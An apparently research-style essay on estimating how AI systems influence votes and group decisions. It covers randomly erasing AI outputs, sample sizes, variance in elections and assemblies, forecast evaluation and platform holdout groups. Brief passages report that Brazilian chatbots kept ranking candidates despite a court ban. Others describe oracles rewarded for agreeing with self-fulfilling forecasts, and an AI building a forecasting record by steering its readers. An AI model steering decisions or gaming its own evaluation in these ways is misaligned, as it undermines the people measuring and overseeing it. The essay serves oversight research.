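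Kuriksha and Hung also assume that a user's behaviour depends only on that user's own connections. In politics, an AI may persuade one person, who persuades a friend, who persuades someone else. Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, study such longer chains and derive the bias that results when researchers assume influence spreads less far than it does.

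Another assumption is that outcomes rise in proportion to exposure. This matters most when estimating outcomes without AI, because a control user with many contacts in the example above still has the feature on roughly an eighth of connections, so the estimate for zero exposure is an extrapolation. If a single AI-written rumour is enough to change a voter's mind, most of the effect occurs between zero and one-eighth exposure, and the corrected estimate will be too small.

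The alternative is to randomise whole communities, so that most contacts are between people in the same group. This reduces leakage, but as Kuriksha and Hung point out, the effective sample size then shrinks towards the number of clusters. If the clusters keep growing, the whole electorate eventually becomes one cluster, and each election again gives only one observation.

### Several AIs

Erasing one AI's output for everyone still leaves people free to ask another AI. In February 2026, Pew found that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, while 51% used no chatbot, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. The four shares add up to about twice the 49% who use any chatbot, so the typical user has probably tried at least two.

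If each AI's output is erased independently, a decision is AI-free only when every AI is erased at once. With n AIs and an erasure rate of ε for each, this has probability εⁿ. For three AIs at 10% each, that is one decision in a thousand. A country with 40 referendums would have a 96% chance of never observing an AI-free outcome, even though each provider would have erased its own output about four times. Raising the individual rates would make AI-free decisions more common but would sacrifice much of the AIs' input. For 10% of decisions to be free of all three, each AI would need an erasure rate of about 46%, and at least one AI would be missing from about 85% of decisions.

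Separate draws can also be misleading. Suppose three AIs give the same recommendation, which moves the vote by 5 points whether people hear it once or three times. Withholding one AI's recommendation changes nothing, so each provider correctly finds that its own AI makes no difference while the others are available, but withholding all three would move the vote by 5 points.

If the effects of the AIs added up, a researcher could estimate each one separately and subtract them all. Kuriksha and Hung need a similar assumption for their method to handle several treatments at once. The result would still be less precise than erasing all the AIs together. With 40 referendums, a standard deviation of 5 points and three AIs each erased in 10% of referendums, the estimated AI-free mean would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 2.5 for four joint erasures. Only joint erasures can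 test whether the effects add up.

Other oracles can also distort a counterfactual oracle's incentives. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with two oracles whose erasure events are E₁ and E₂. The operators want to know E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's best answer is E(F|E₁), which may include cases where people read the second oracle's answer. If three oracles each have an independent 10% chance of erasure, the other two are both erased in only 1% of the cases where the first is rewarded. In the remaining 99%, the first has to predict a world that at least one other oracle has influenced. If the others make self-fulfilling forecasts, the first is rewarded for agreeing with them.

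### One shared draw

The remedy is to make one random draw for each decision and apply it to every AI. At a rate of 10%, the outputs of all participating AIs would be withheld from a tenth of decisions, however many AIs there are, and each provider would withhold its output no more often than before. The AIs would record their outputs before the draw, which would use a source of random numbers that no provider could predict or influence.

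This would require every provider to agree in advance on a list of decisions, when withholding starts and ends, and what counts as output about a decision. If withholding starts late, earlier influence remains. A voter who settled on a candidate in August after weeks of talking to a chatbot would still not be AI-free if the chatbot stopped discussing the election in October. The agreement would also have to cover search summaries and AI-written news, and it could hardly apply to models that people run on their own computers.

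Brazil's 2026 election shows how hard it is to silence several AIs at once, although the rules there were permanent and involved no random draw. In March the Superior Electoral Court barred AI providers from ranking, recommending or favouring candidates, even at a user's request. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, put election questions to seven chatbots in early July. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers still ranked candidates, from 76% for Perplexity to 100% for Claude and Grok. When asked for the best candidate, Claude always declined to give an opinion first, then put the candidates in an order.

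These figures depend on a broad definition of ranking that includes naming only a few candidates without a reason for the choice. The court's own disinformation unit praised the tools in September for "extremely responsible behavior", according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). A survey by FGV, a Brazilian university, found that chatbots avoided recommending anyone but named President Lula first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both leading candidates, according to Caparroz's *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (2026). Whether such an answer counts as withheld depends on the definition, and a shared erasure would need a fixed definition before the first draw.

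It would also need independent checks. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil had the ban but no public tests of whether chatbots complied with it. ITS Rio has since built an archive of daily chatbot answers, which outside researchers can request, and a similar archive could record how much output got through during an erasure. Output that gets through dilutes the estimate in the same way as interference. If 90% of the output that a shared erasure should have blocked still got through, and the chatbots' influence were proportional to the answers they gave, the study would find only a tenth of the true effect.

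## How much do group decisions vary without any AI?

If σ, the standard deviation of the yes share, is 10 points instead of the 5 assumed in the referendum example, every minimum detectable effect doubles. We can estimate a realistic σ from decisions that groups made before chatbots existed. It depends heavily on the kind of group and question.

One decision can differ from the next because of who takes part, who chairs, what the question is, when the group decides and where it lives. If these influences are unrelated to each other, their variances add up:

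σ² = σ²(members) + σ²(chair) + σ²(question) + σ²(date) + σ²(place)

Because the total is calculated from squared standard deviations, the largest source of variation dominates. Two sources with standard deviations of 12 and 5 points give a total of 13, not 17. Some groups also have fewer sources of variation. For a city council with the same members and chair all year, only the question and the date vary, whereas a programme that convenes a new citizens' assembly in a new town each time has all five sources.

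### Who takes part

The luck of who turns up matters a great deal in a citizens' assembly, though it barely matters in an election with millions of voters. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median assembly or similar body in the OECD's database has 40 members. If 60% of a population supports a policy, the share of supporters among 40 people drawn at random has a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points, and in 95% of draws it falls between 45% and 75%. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who first proposed such bodies, had about a thousand members in mind, which would reduce the standard deviation to 1.5 points.

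Those figures describe opinions before discussion. Once it starts, a persuasive member or an awkward first hour can influence the whole group, so Spada and Peixoto treat an assembly as a single unit, like an electorate. Adding members to one assembly makes its starting opinions more typical of the population, but averaging out the peculiarities of one group's discussion requires more assemblies.

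Two juries could easily reach different verdicts on the same evidence because of which jurors were drawn, even if no one reasoned badly. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room*, deliberation reverses the initial majority in only about one case in ten. If 60% of the public would favour conviction on hearing the evidence, about 16% of randomly drawn juries of twelve would begin with a majority for acquittal, and another 18% would begin evenly split.

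In the cases with data, the median acceptance rate for invitations is 4%, and the people who accept probably differ from those who don't. If the same sort of people accept every time, this biases the assisted and AI-free outcomes similarly without adding noise. Most of the bias should cancel when a researcher subtracts one outcome from the other, but it remains in the AI-free mean, which then describes the people who are willing to attend.

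### Who chairs

In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe held a National Forum in which citizens across the country discussed how to use expected oil revenues. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied 148 of the discussion groups, which met at 56 sites under randomly assigned leaders. The leader's identity often explained more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

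If the share is exactly a third, giving every group the same leader would reduce σ by 18% and the number of decisions a study needs by a third. But shares like this are partly due to chance unless the analysis corrects for it. If 30 leaders split 148 groups between them, differences between the leaders' averages would account for about a fifth of the variation even if it made no difference who led. The authors also note that every group had a leader, so there were no leaderless groups for comparison. The experiment therefore shows how much leaders differed from each other, but it could not have detected whether they all influenced their groups in the same direction.

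*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that facilitators or other members of a participant's small group had distorted the effects of deliberation among voters in Tanzania. Soon after the discovery of large gas reserves there, the researchers invited a nationally representative sample of voters to an event with prominent experts and small-group discussions. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of gas revenues, for limits on government borrowing and for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home.

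The settings may explain part of the disagreement. Everyone at the Tanzanian event could hear the same experts, which gives small groups a lot in common, while São Tomé's groups met all over the country. The two findings may also be closer than they look, because one concerns the opinions of individuals and the other the conclusions of groups. Suppose facilitators account for 4% of the variance between individuals, which a survey could easily miss, and each group has 15 members. Averaging within groups shrinks the variance from personal differences to 0.96/15, or 0.064, but leaves the variance from facilitators at 0.04, which is 38% of the new total. An influence too weak to notice in individuals can therefore be one of the main sources of the variation between groups, which σ measures.

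*Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Myanmar that, unlike the São Tomé study, included groups without leaders. The researchers worked with a trade union confederation that wanted garment workers' views before a minimum wage negotiation. Workers from 17 factories discussed the wage for half an hour in 202 groups of five or six. Some groups included a union leader from the workers' own factory, some included a leader from another factory, and the rest had no leader. Nobody announced the leaders or told them what to do.

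In groups with a leader, the average distance between a worker's preferred wage and the union's was 22% smaller than in leaderless groups (p = 0.023). Workers' views did not detectably move towards the median worker's, so the leaders seem to have spread the union's position more than they collected the members' views. In the transcripts, leaders rarely mentioned their role and relied mainly on supplying information. Leaders from other factories seemed to have a similar effect, although that estimate was less certain (p = 0.139). Workers' expectations of the final wage didn't converge on the union's, perhaps because those expectations had been much closer together from the start.

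A group can therefore have a low σ and still be influenced. Chairs who share an opinion can make groups' decisions more alike while shifting them all in the same direction. In a study of an AI, a chair who leads every decision adds no noise, but the AI-free outcome still includes that chair's influence. Where chairs rotate, researchers should draw decisions for erasure at random, regardless of the rota, so that a forceful chair is no more likely to preside over erased decisions than over assisted ones.

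### The question and the date

Swiss voters decided 13 national proposals in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. The official yes shares ranged from 32% to 64%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. On a single day that November, 61% supported an initiative to strengthen nursing and 32% supported choosing federal judges by lot. Nearly the same people voted on both, so almost all of that gap comes from the questions.

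Voters face roughly the same choice at each election. In the 19 US presidential elections from 1948 to 2020, the Democratic share of the two-party vote had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Candidates change, so this variation isn't purely an effect of the date, but it gives an idea of how far events and personalities move an electorate.

A σ of 5 points is reasonable for national elections between two established parties but much too low for referendums on assorted subjects. The estimates of σ for both kinds of vote are imprecise because they come from few results. If results follow a bell curve, the 13 referendums are compatible with a σ from about 8 to 19 points, and the 19 elections are compatible with a σ from about 4 to 8 points.

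### Randomising how villages decide

Sometimes a group picks one option from several, and researchers can record only the choice, not the vote shares. Olken (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied such choices in Indonesia, in what he believed was the first field experiment to randomly assign a political process itself.

The villages were applying for small infrastructure grants under a national programme. Each put forward two proposals, a general one and one that only women chose. Village meetings normally chose the proposals, with about 48 people attending from an average population of 2,200. In randomly selected villages, residents voted by ballot instead, and about 800 took part. Hamlets nominated candidate projects in the same way under both procedures. The working paper covers 48 villages. The later summary, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Direct Democracy and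 Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, reports 49, of which 17 held a plebiscite and 32 held meetings.

Voting increased satisfaction with the programme by 13 percentage points, and the share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes by 21. It changed the projects themselves far less. Olken found no detectable difference in the type of general project (p = 0.79 or 0.87, depending on which options the analysis included), though some locations shifted and the women's projects went to poorer hamlets more often.

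How large a change in project type could 49 villages have revealed? Roads and bridges made up 64% of general projects. A choice with a 64% chance has a standard deviation of √(0.64 × 0.36), or 48 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two sets of villages is

48 × √(1/17 + 1/32) = 14.4 points

and 2.8 times that, for 80% power, is about 40 points. Voting would have had to push the share of roads and bridges from 64% down to around 25% for the experiment to detect it reliably. An increase is a little easier to detect, because shares close to 100% vary less, but it would still have to be about 30 points. Finding a 10-point change would take around 720 villages, half of them voting. Olken himself warns that so small a sample could have missed small effects on project choice. The null result is weak evidence that the procedure made no difference, and it leaves room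 for changes that most politicians would consider enormous.

The experiment shows that real communities will let a random draw determine how they make a binding decision about what to request, which is encouraging for erasure. The sample needed is also easier to reach than it is for elections, since the programme financed projects in about 15,000 villages a year.

Three villages used a different procedure from the one they had drawn. Olken analysed them according to the original draw, because villages that switch may differ from those that don't. An erasure study should do the same when a group sees an output that was meant to be withheld, or when an official withholds one that the group was meant to see.

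Bargaining can also link one decision to another. In one village with a plebiscite, the head persuaded the people of one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. Olken suggests that men who dealt with each other year after year could use such promises to offset a change in procedure. Council members may make similar deals over motions. If they do, 40 linked decisions can carry less information than 40 independent ones, and an AI's effect on one vote may show up as a concession in another.

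### Putting the same question to several groups

The most direct way to measure the noise in a deliberating group is to give several groups the same question and compare their answers, but very few people have done this. Spada and Peixoto think that only a combination of several independent assemblies, drawn from one large sample, could begin to justify a claim to represent the public. They know of no case where anyone has tried this.

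The closest example is a set of three Scottish citizens' juries that met in the winter of 2013–14, analysed in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021). Each jury spent two Saturdays on the principles that should govern windfarm development. All three had the same format, facilitators and witnesses, except that two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. Jurors answered six questions about wind power on four occasions, and the researchers added up the answers into a score from −12 (most negative) to +12 (most positive).

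| Jury | Windfarms nearby | Jurors | Average at start | After the witnesses | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None | 15 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | Proposed | 14 | 0.4 | −6.6 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | Operating | 18 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

All three juries started mildly favourable or neutral. Two finished close to where they started, and the third finished strongly opposed. Holding only the Helensburgh jury would have led to a very different conclusion about Scottish opinion than holding only the Aberfeldy one.

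Luck in recruiting jurors can't explain how far apart the three averages ended up. At the start, they had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, close to the 1.5 that random draws of about 16 people with opinions this varied would typically produce. By the end, the standard deviation had risen to 5.7 points, roughly four times what random draws would produce. Most of the increase happened on the first day, when jurors heard and questioned the witnesses.

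Thompson and colleagues had predicted that opinions would be most negative in Helensburgh, because people tend to resist a change they expect but had no part in planning. A real local difference is therefore plausible. But with only one jury per town, we can't separate the effect of the town from the effects of who came (Helensburgh's jury had ten men and four women, Aberfeldy's six men and twelve women) and how their discussion went. A second jury in each town would have helped separate these effects.

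The same data provide some evidence of how much the date matters when the people stay the same. No jury's average moved by more than 1.1 points between the two Saturdays, which were two or three weeks apart, although jurors had a handbook to read and received written answers from the witnesses. Averages therefore changed little over a few weeks, but they will change more over the years between elections.

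*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested whether an online jury with the same members would decide similar cases consistently. The researchers brought each jury back for a similar case, but changed the pseudonyms on screen so that members didn't realise they had deliberated together before. The study had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that a chance remark early on could lead the same group to a different judgment each time.

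This consistency suggests that discussion adds little noise of its own, which helps bodies with a stable membership. Hu and colleagues attribute part of it to polarisation, because discussion hardened whatever majority a jury started with. A jury with the same members starts with the same majority, so the result repeats. When a body recruits new members each time, however, a slim majority that arose by luck can harden into a firm decision.

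ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* describes a larger study in which 54 mock juries, 24 in person and 30 online, considered the same civil trial materials. The average results for the two formats were nearly identical on most measures, but individual juries could still have disagreed often. If exactly half the juries in each format found for the plaintiff, two juries picked at random would agree only half the time. With so few juries, the verdict rates of the two formats would have to differ by about 38 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

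### A range for σ

For the percentage voting yes, a σ of about 5 to 20 points is defensible. Two-party national elections fall at the bottom of that range, and referendums on mixed subjects fall near the middle, at about 12.

For assemblies of 40 people, the standard deviation (σ) depends heavily on what differs between them. If each one considers the same question in the same place under the same chair, random selection of members alone gives a σ of about 8 points, and the real figure is probably higher because members influence each other. If the questions vary as much as the Swiss proposals did, the variance is 8² + 12², or 208. If the chairs also rotate and account for a third of the total variance, as in São Tomé, the variance rises to 312 and σ to about 18. Even this may be too low when each assembly meets in a different town. The Scottish juries' final averages had a standard deviation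 equal to 24% of the length of the scale, although that scale measured attitudes rather than votes.

| Kind of decision | σ | Detectable effect, 4 of 40 erased | Detectable effect, 20 of 40 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party national elections | 5.5 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| Assemblies of 40, same question, place and chair | at least 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Referendums on mixed subjects | 12 | 18 | 11 |
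| Assemblies of 40, mixed questions and rotating chairs | 18 | 27 | 16 |

When only the winning option is recorded, σ is far larger. It is 48 points for the Indonesian villages' choice of roads and bridges, and 30 points even for a council that passes nine motions in ten.

A legislature or electorate with long records can and should calculate σ from its own past votes before it chooses an erasure rate. Some of the variation is predictable. For example, few people would have expected a proposal to choose judges by lot to be as popular as one to support nurses. A researcher who can forecast such differences need not count all of the variation as noise. Without such forecasts, detecting a 3-point effect with a realistic σ of 12 points takes about 500 referendums instead of 87, even with half the outputs erased. Switzerland would need close to 60 years to hold that many, even if every proposal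 counted as a separate observation.

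## How long would it take to test predictions of AI-free outcomes?

At an erasure rate of 10%, only about four of a country's 40 referendums can test a predictor of AI-free outcomes, whether it is the counterfactual oracle or a statistical model of past votes.

People who forecast US presidential elections also have very few results to learn from. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections it takes to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

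### Beating a coin-flipper

Their simplest comparison is between a forecaster and a pundit who picks each winner by flipping a coin. They assume that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit knows nothing about the forecasts, and that elections are independent of each other. They chose these generous assumptions to make each election as informative as possible.

Suppose a forecaster is right 75% of the time, which matches the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's record of three winners in four elections. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead of a coin flip, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than the coin. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections. A conventional significance test needs a similar number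 of elections for the 75% forecaster, about 30, to show at 80% power that the forecaster beats chance.

Comparing two good forecasters takes far longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagine repeating an election under identical conditions, with the favourite winning 89% of the time. One forecaster always predicts 89% and the other always predicts 85%. Judged by mean squared error, the first has the better record only if the favourite has won more than 87% of the elections so far, because 87% is midway between the two forecasts. After n elections, the favourite's win percentage typically differs from 89% by about 31/√n points, so the 2-point margin between 89% and 87% becomes reliable only after about 650 elections. Their exact figure is 647, which would take 2,588 years at one election every four years.

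The paper reports the same waiting times for mean absolute error, but its formula contradicts this. Under absolute error, the more confident forecast scores better whenever the favourite has won more than half the elections, so the 89% forecaster would reach the 95% mark after only three elections. A forecaster who announced 100% would then score better than both. A test on erased decisions therefore needs a proper scoring rule, as the oracle's reward does.

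### More results from the same election

Each presidential election also produces 51 separate results, from the 50 states and the District of Columbia. For a forecaster who is equally accurate everywhere, Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the measured accuracy after T elections in m states as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(mT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong call and ρ is the correlation between calls in different states. This is the same arithmetic as the effective number of units, applied to the forecaster's mistakes instead of the votes. Additional states shrink only the first term. If a forecaster calls 90% of states correctly and ρ is 0.2, the standard error after ten elections is 4.4 percentage points. Unlimited states would reduce it only to 4.2, whereas 51 independent states would bring it down to 1.3.

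Such mistakes can be strongly correlated, as the 2026 midterms show. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to favour either party, a split that lopsided would occur in fewer than one in 200 elections.

State results do help in some comparisons, though. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and measured how long the true model took to reliably outscore four real rivals. It took between 29 and 529 elections when the models were scored on squared error in the national electoral vote, but only 14 to 22 when they were scored on their probabilities for each state. The wait may be shorter because a single national swing cannot make up for a rival's errors when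 its forecasts are too high in some states and too low in others. Even so, 14 elections take 56 years, and the simulation assumes that nothing about politics changes in that time. A forecaster can also do better on the average state but worse on the national winner, which depends on a few close states.

Scoring the same forecast every day adds even less information. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared three statistical models with the betting market Polymarket from August 2024 to election day, testing whether a trader who believed each model would have made money. No model beat the market on the presidency, but some did so convincingly in less visible races. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who worked on one of the models, replied that the daily prices were still a sample of one because they all concerned a single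 national election.

### Waiting for erased elections

The following figures extend Grimmer and colleagues' results to erasure, which they did not consider. At an erasure rate of 10%, an average of one decision in ten is a test case, so every wait is ten times as long. The last column applies the same numbers to Swiss national proposals, at 8.5 a year, and counts each as independent.

| Comparison | Test cases | Decisions at 10% erasure | Years, elections every four years | Years, Swiss proposals |
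|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right, against a coin | 6 | 60 | 240 | 7 |
| 75% right, against a coin | 24 | 240 | 960 | 28 |
| 65% right, against a coin | 65 | 650 | 2,600 | 76 |
| 55% right, against a coin | 559 | 5,590 | 22,360 | 660 |
| 89% forecast, against 85% | 647 | 6,470 | 25,880 | 760 |

The 240 elections are only an average. To have a 95% chance of at least 24 erasures, a country would need about 320.

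A council that takes 200 decisions in a few years could test a 75% predictor in a reasonable time, but it could not tell which of two good predictors is better. The assumption of fixed skill is also much harder to defend for an AI than for a pundit. Nobody will run the same AI for 28 years, and a new version may be better or worse than the one that built up the record. Developers could test the new version on old erased decisions, but the test is fair only if its training data contain nothing about how those votes turned out.

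### Scoring vote shares

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Gelman agreed that there are too few elections to rank reasonable forecasts, but disputed that it takes so long to tell a skilled forecaster from a coin flip. His main objection was that Grimmer and colleagues scored only whether a forecast picked the winner. Ronald Reagan won the 1984 election in a landslide, for example, and a model that predicts about 60% of the vote for him deserves more credit than one that merely picks him. Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take 48 years to show that even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time beats a coin flip, but that calculation still scores only the winner.

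How much time would vote shares save? Suppose results follow a bell curve centred on 50%, and an uninformed rival predicts 50% every time. If a forecaster calls a fraction p of winners correctly, the correlation between forecasts and results is sin(π(p − ½)). At p = 75% it is 0.71, so the forecasts explain half the variance. With a standard deviation of 5.5 points, as in US presidential elections since 1948, the forecaster typically misses by 3.9 points and the rival by 5.5. The chance that the forecaster has the smaller total squared error after n elections is

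P(t < ½√n · tan(π(p − ½)))

where t follows the t distribution with n degrees of freedom. This chance passes 95% at the following points:

| Winners called correctly | Elections, scoring winners | Elections, scoring vote shares | Decisions at 10% erasure, scoring vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 85% | 12 | 5 | 50 |
| 75% | 24 | 13 | 130 |
| 65% | 65 | 44 | 440 |
| 55% | 559 | 434 | 4,340 |

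Using vote shares cuts the testing time by more than half for a good predictor and by less than a quarter for a poor one. Testing the 85% forecaster in the reply would take 20 years instead of 48, or 200 instead of 480 with erasure. Those 200 years correspond to about six years of Swiss proposals.

Real elections give some support to both sides. Grimmer and colleagues list the errors of forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. From 1992 to 2020, the average of these forecasts typically missed the two-party vote by 2.6 points, but those elections were close, and a flat guess of 50% would have missed by only 2.7. FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts, which use polls, typically missed by 1 point from 2008 to 2020, compared with 2.4 for the flat guess, and were closer in all four elections. Its record of picking three winners out of four looks like much weaker evidence of skill,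 since a coin-flipper does at least as well 31% of the time.

Vote shares are less useful for choosing between good predictors. If forecasts typically miss by 2.5 points, win probabilities of 89% and 85% correspond to predicted shares less than half a point apart. Telling them apart would take about 300 elections, or 1,200 years, which is better than 2,588 but no more practical. For example, poll-based forecasts were closer in 2008 and 2012, forecasts based on fundamentals were closer in 2016 and 2020, and their average errors over all four elections were almost identical.

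For erasure, the comparison that matters most is between a predictor's forecast of the AI-free outcome and its forecast of the assisted one. If the first is no closer to the results of erased votes, there is no evidence that the predictor has captured the AI's influence. Suppose the AI shifts votes by d points and the better forecast typically misses by s points. That forecast has a 95% chance of the better record after

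n = (3.29s/d)²

erased votes. With s = 2.5, a 3-point influence takes eight erased elections and a 1-point influence takes 68. At a rate of 10%, these numbers become 80 and 680 elections. Referendums on mixed subjects are harder to predict. If the typical miss is 6 points, a 3-point influence takes 44 erased proposals, which Switzerland would accumulate in about 50 years.

### Overconfidence

Some bad predictors fail much sooner. Gelman's *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (2024) notes that past results can rule out extreme overconfidence, as in the forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. Suppose a predictor assigns 99% probability to its predicted outcome for each of ten erased votes. It has a 0.4% chance of getting two or more wrong if that confidence is justified, but a 76% chance if it is right only 75% of the time.

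Ten cases are much less informative about a cautious predictor. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten events, each forecast at 70% probability. Any success rate between about 50% and 90% would be consistent with that forecast. A group with few erasures can therefore reject a badly overconfident predictor, but it can't confirm that a cautious one is right.

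When there is only one result to judge by, overconfidence can look like skill. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, ranked eight forecasts and markets by squared error after Democrats won the House. His own site had given them a 98% chance and came first, Silver Bulletin came second with 96%, and Decision Desk HQ came last with 84%. More confident forecasts ranked higher, so even an unjustified forecast of 100% would have come first. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have put any of the eight first.

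### Judging the method

The mathematician Daigle (2024), in *Election predictions can't be proven*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the standard of scientific certainty, because people make most decisions without it. He notes that investors can't wait until they know which companies will succeed. He would judge a forecaster by the model's assumptions and its record on other questions, such as congressional races.

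Examining a model can reveal faults before any votes come in. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model implied that Donald Trump had a 30% chance of losing the presidency even if he won California. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues found this implausible, because a Republican who wins California has almost certainly won a landslide. They concluded that the model treated the states as too independent. Their own model for *The Economist* at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. That also seemed too high, so they looked for the cause and found bugs, but the corrected figure was still 98%.

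A predictor of AI-free outcomes can go through similar checks. For example, researchers could change only the AI's recommendation on a motion and run the predictor again. The prediction should stay the same, because under erasure nobody sees the recommendation. A predictor that fails this check is faulty, however accurate its past predictions were. Passing is much weaker evidence that a predictor works, since it could ignore the recommendation and still be wrong about what the group wants. Grimmer and colleagues similarly argue that, for elections, theoretical criteria can eliminate "psychics and prescient barn animals" but rarely settle disputes between serious methods.

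They also doubt that skill in sports or congressional races carries over to presidential elections. An AI may also have a good record on published forecasts because it steered the people who read them. Daigle's suggestion can therefore work for AI-free outcomes only if the other questions also come from decisions where nobody saw the forecast.

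## What do long-running holdout groups in industry show?

Electorates decide too rarely to supply many erased votes, but online platforms have millions of users, and some have withheld a feature from a holdout group for years. When someone opens an account, software converts the account number into an effectively random number that determines whether that person joins the group. The assignment lasts as long as the account. Software assigns new accounts the same way, so the group remains a constant share of users as the platform grows. Analysts compare an average outcome in the holdout group, such as time spent on the platform, with the average among users who have the feature.

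A holdout is permanent, while an erasure lasts for one decision, so the holdout comparison also measures effects that take months or years to build.

### Why firms run tests for years

Most online tests are much shorter than long-running holdouts. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and a platform with over ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 of them a year.

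A short test can get even the direction of an effect wrong. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the formula that ranked posts. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook cut irrelevant notifications, users spent less time on the platform at first and more after a year.

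Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch a feature would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also suspected that reversals are overrepresented in publications because they are more interesting. Effects more often change in size. Badges on Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run.

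Effects can also grow over time. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the music service Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, to different amounts of advertising. The heaviest schedule had more than twice as many ads as the lightest. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analysed the results for almost 35 million people. After 21 months, listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. People may need months to notice slightly more ads and change a habit. An assembly could respond to an AI adviser just as slowly, in which case its first few votes would provide little evidence about the adviser's eventual influence.

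Firms can also withhold a series of changes from the same group. If a platform makes a hundred changes that each raise activity by 0.05%, it will struggle to detect the effect of any one of them, but users who receive none will end up about 5% less active than everyone else.

### Facebook users without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of about 0.5% of its users, or roughly 14.5 million people, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026). The company makes most of its profit from advertising and wants to know if the ads start to damage the service.

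Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. About a third of those surveyed were in the ad-free holdout group. Each person was offered between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month, and a random sample of those who accepted later received the offer for real. The researchers used the share who refused at each price to estimate the price at which half would refuse. That price was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them (p = 0.43).

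The minimum detectable effect was $3.18 a month, or about 10% of the service's value to the median user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the standard error by 2.8, the same multiplier as in the referendum example. The survey would have missed a loss half that size about 70% of the time. By coincidence, $3.18 was also Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide in early 2022. The survey therefore rules out a strong dislike of ads, but ads could still cost users an amount that is substantial compared with what Facebook earns per user.

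In the same groups, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them (p < 0.001). A holdout study can find an effect on one outcome but not on another, so one null result doesn't show that the feature changes nothing.

### Twitter's chronological feed

Twitter began ranking posts with a personalised algorithm in 2016 but kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a treatment group of 4% of accounts, which had the algorithm.

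The researchers measured how much the algorithm increased the reach of politicians' posts. The treatment group is four times as large as the control group, so if a party's posts reach 8,000 people in the treatment group and 1,000 in the control group, a user with the algorithm is twice as likely to see them. This counts as 100% amplification. The researchers applied the measure to 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries over four and a half months in 2020.

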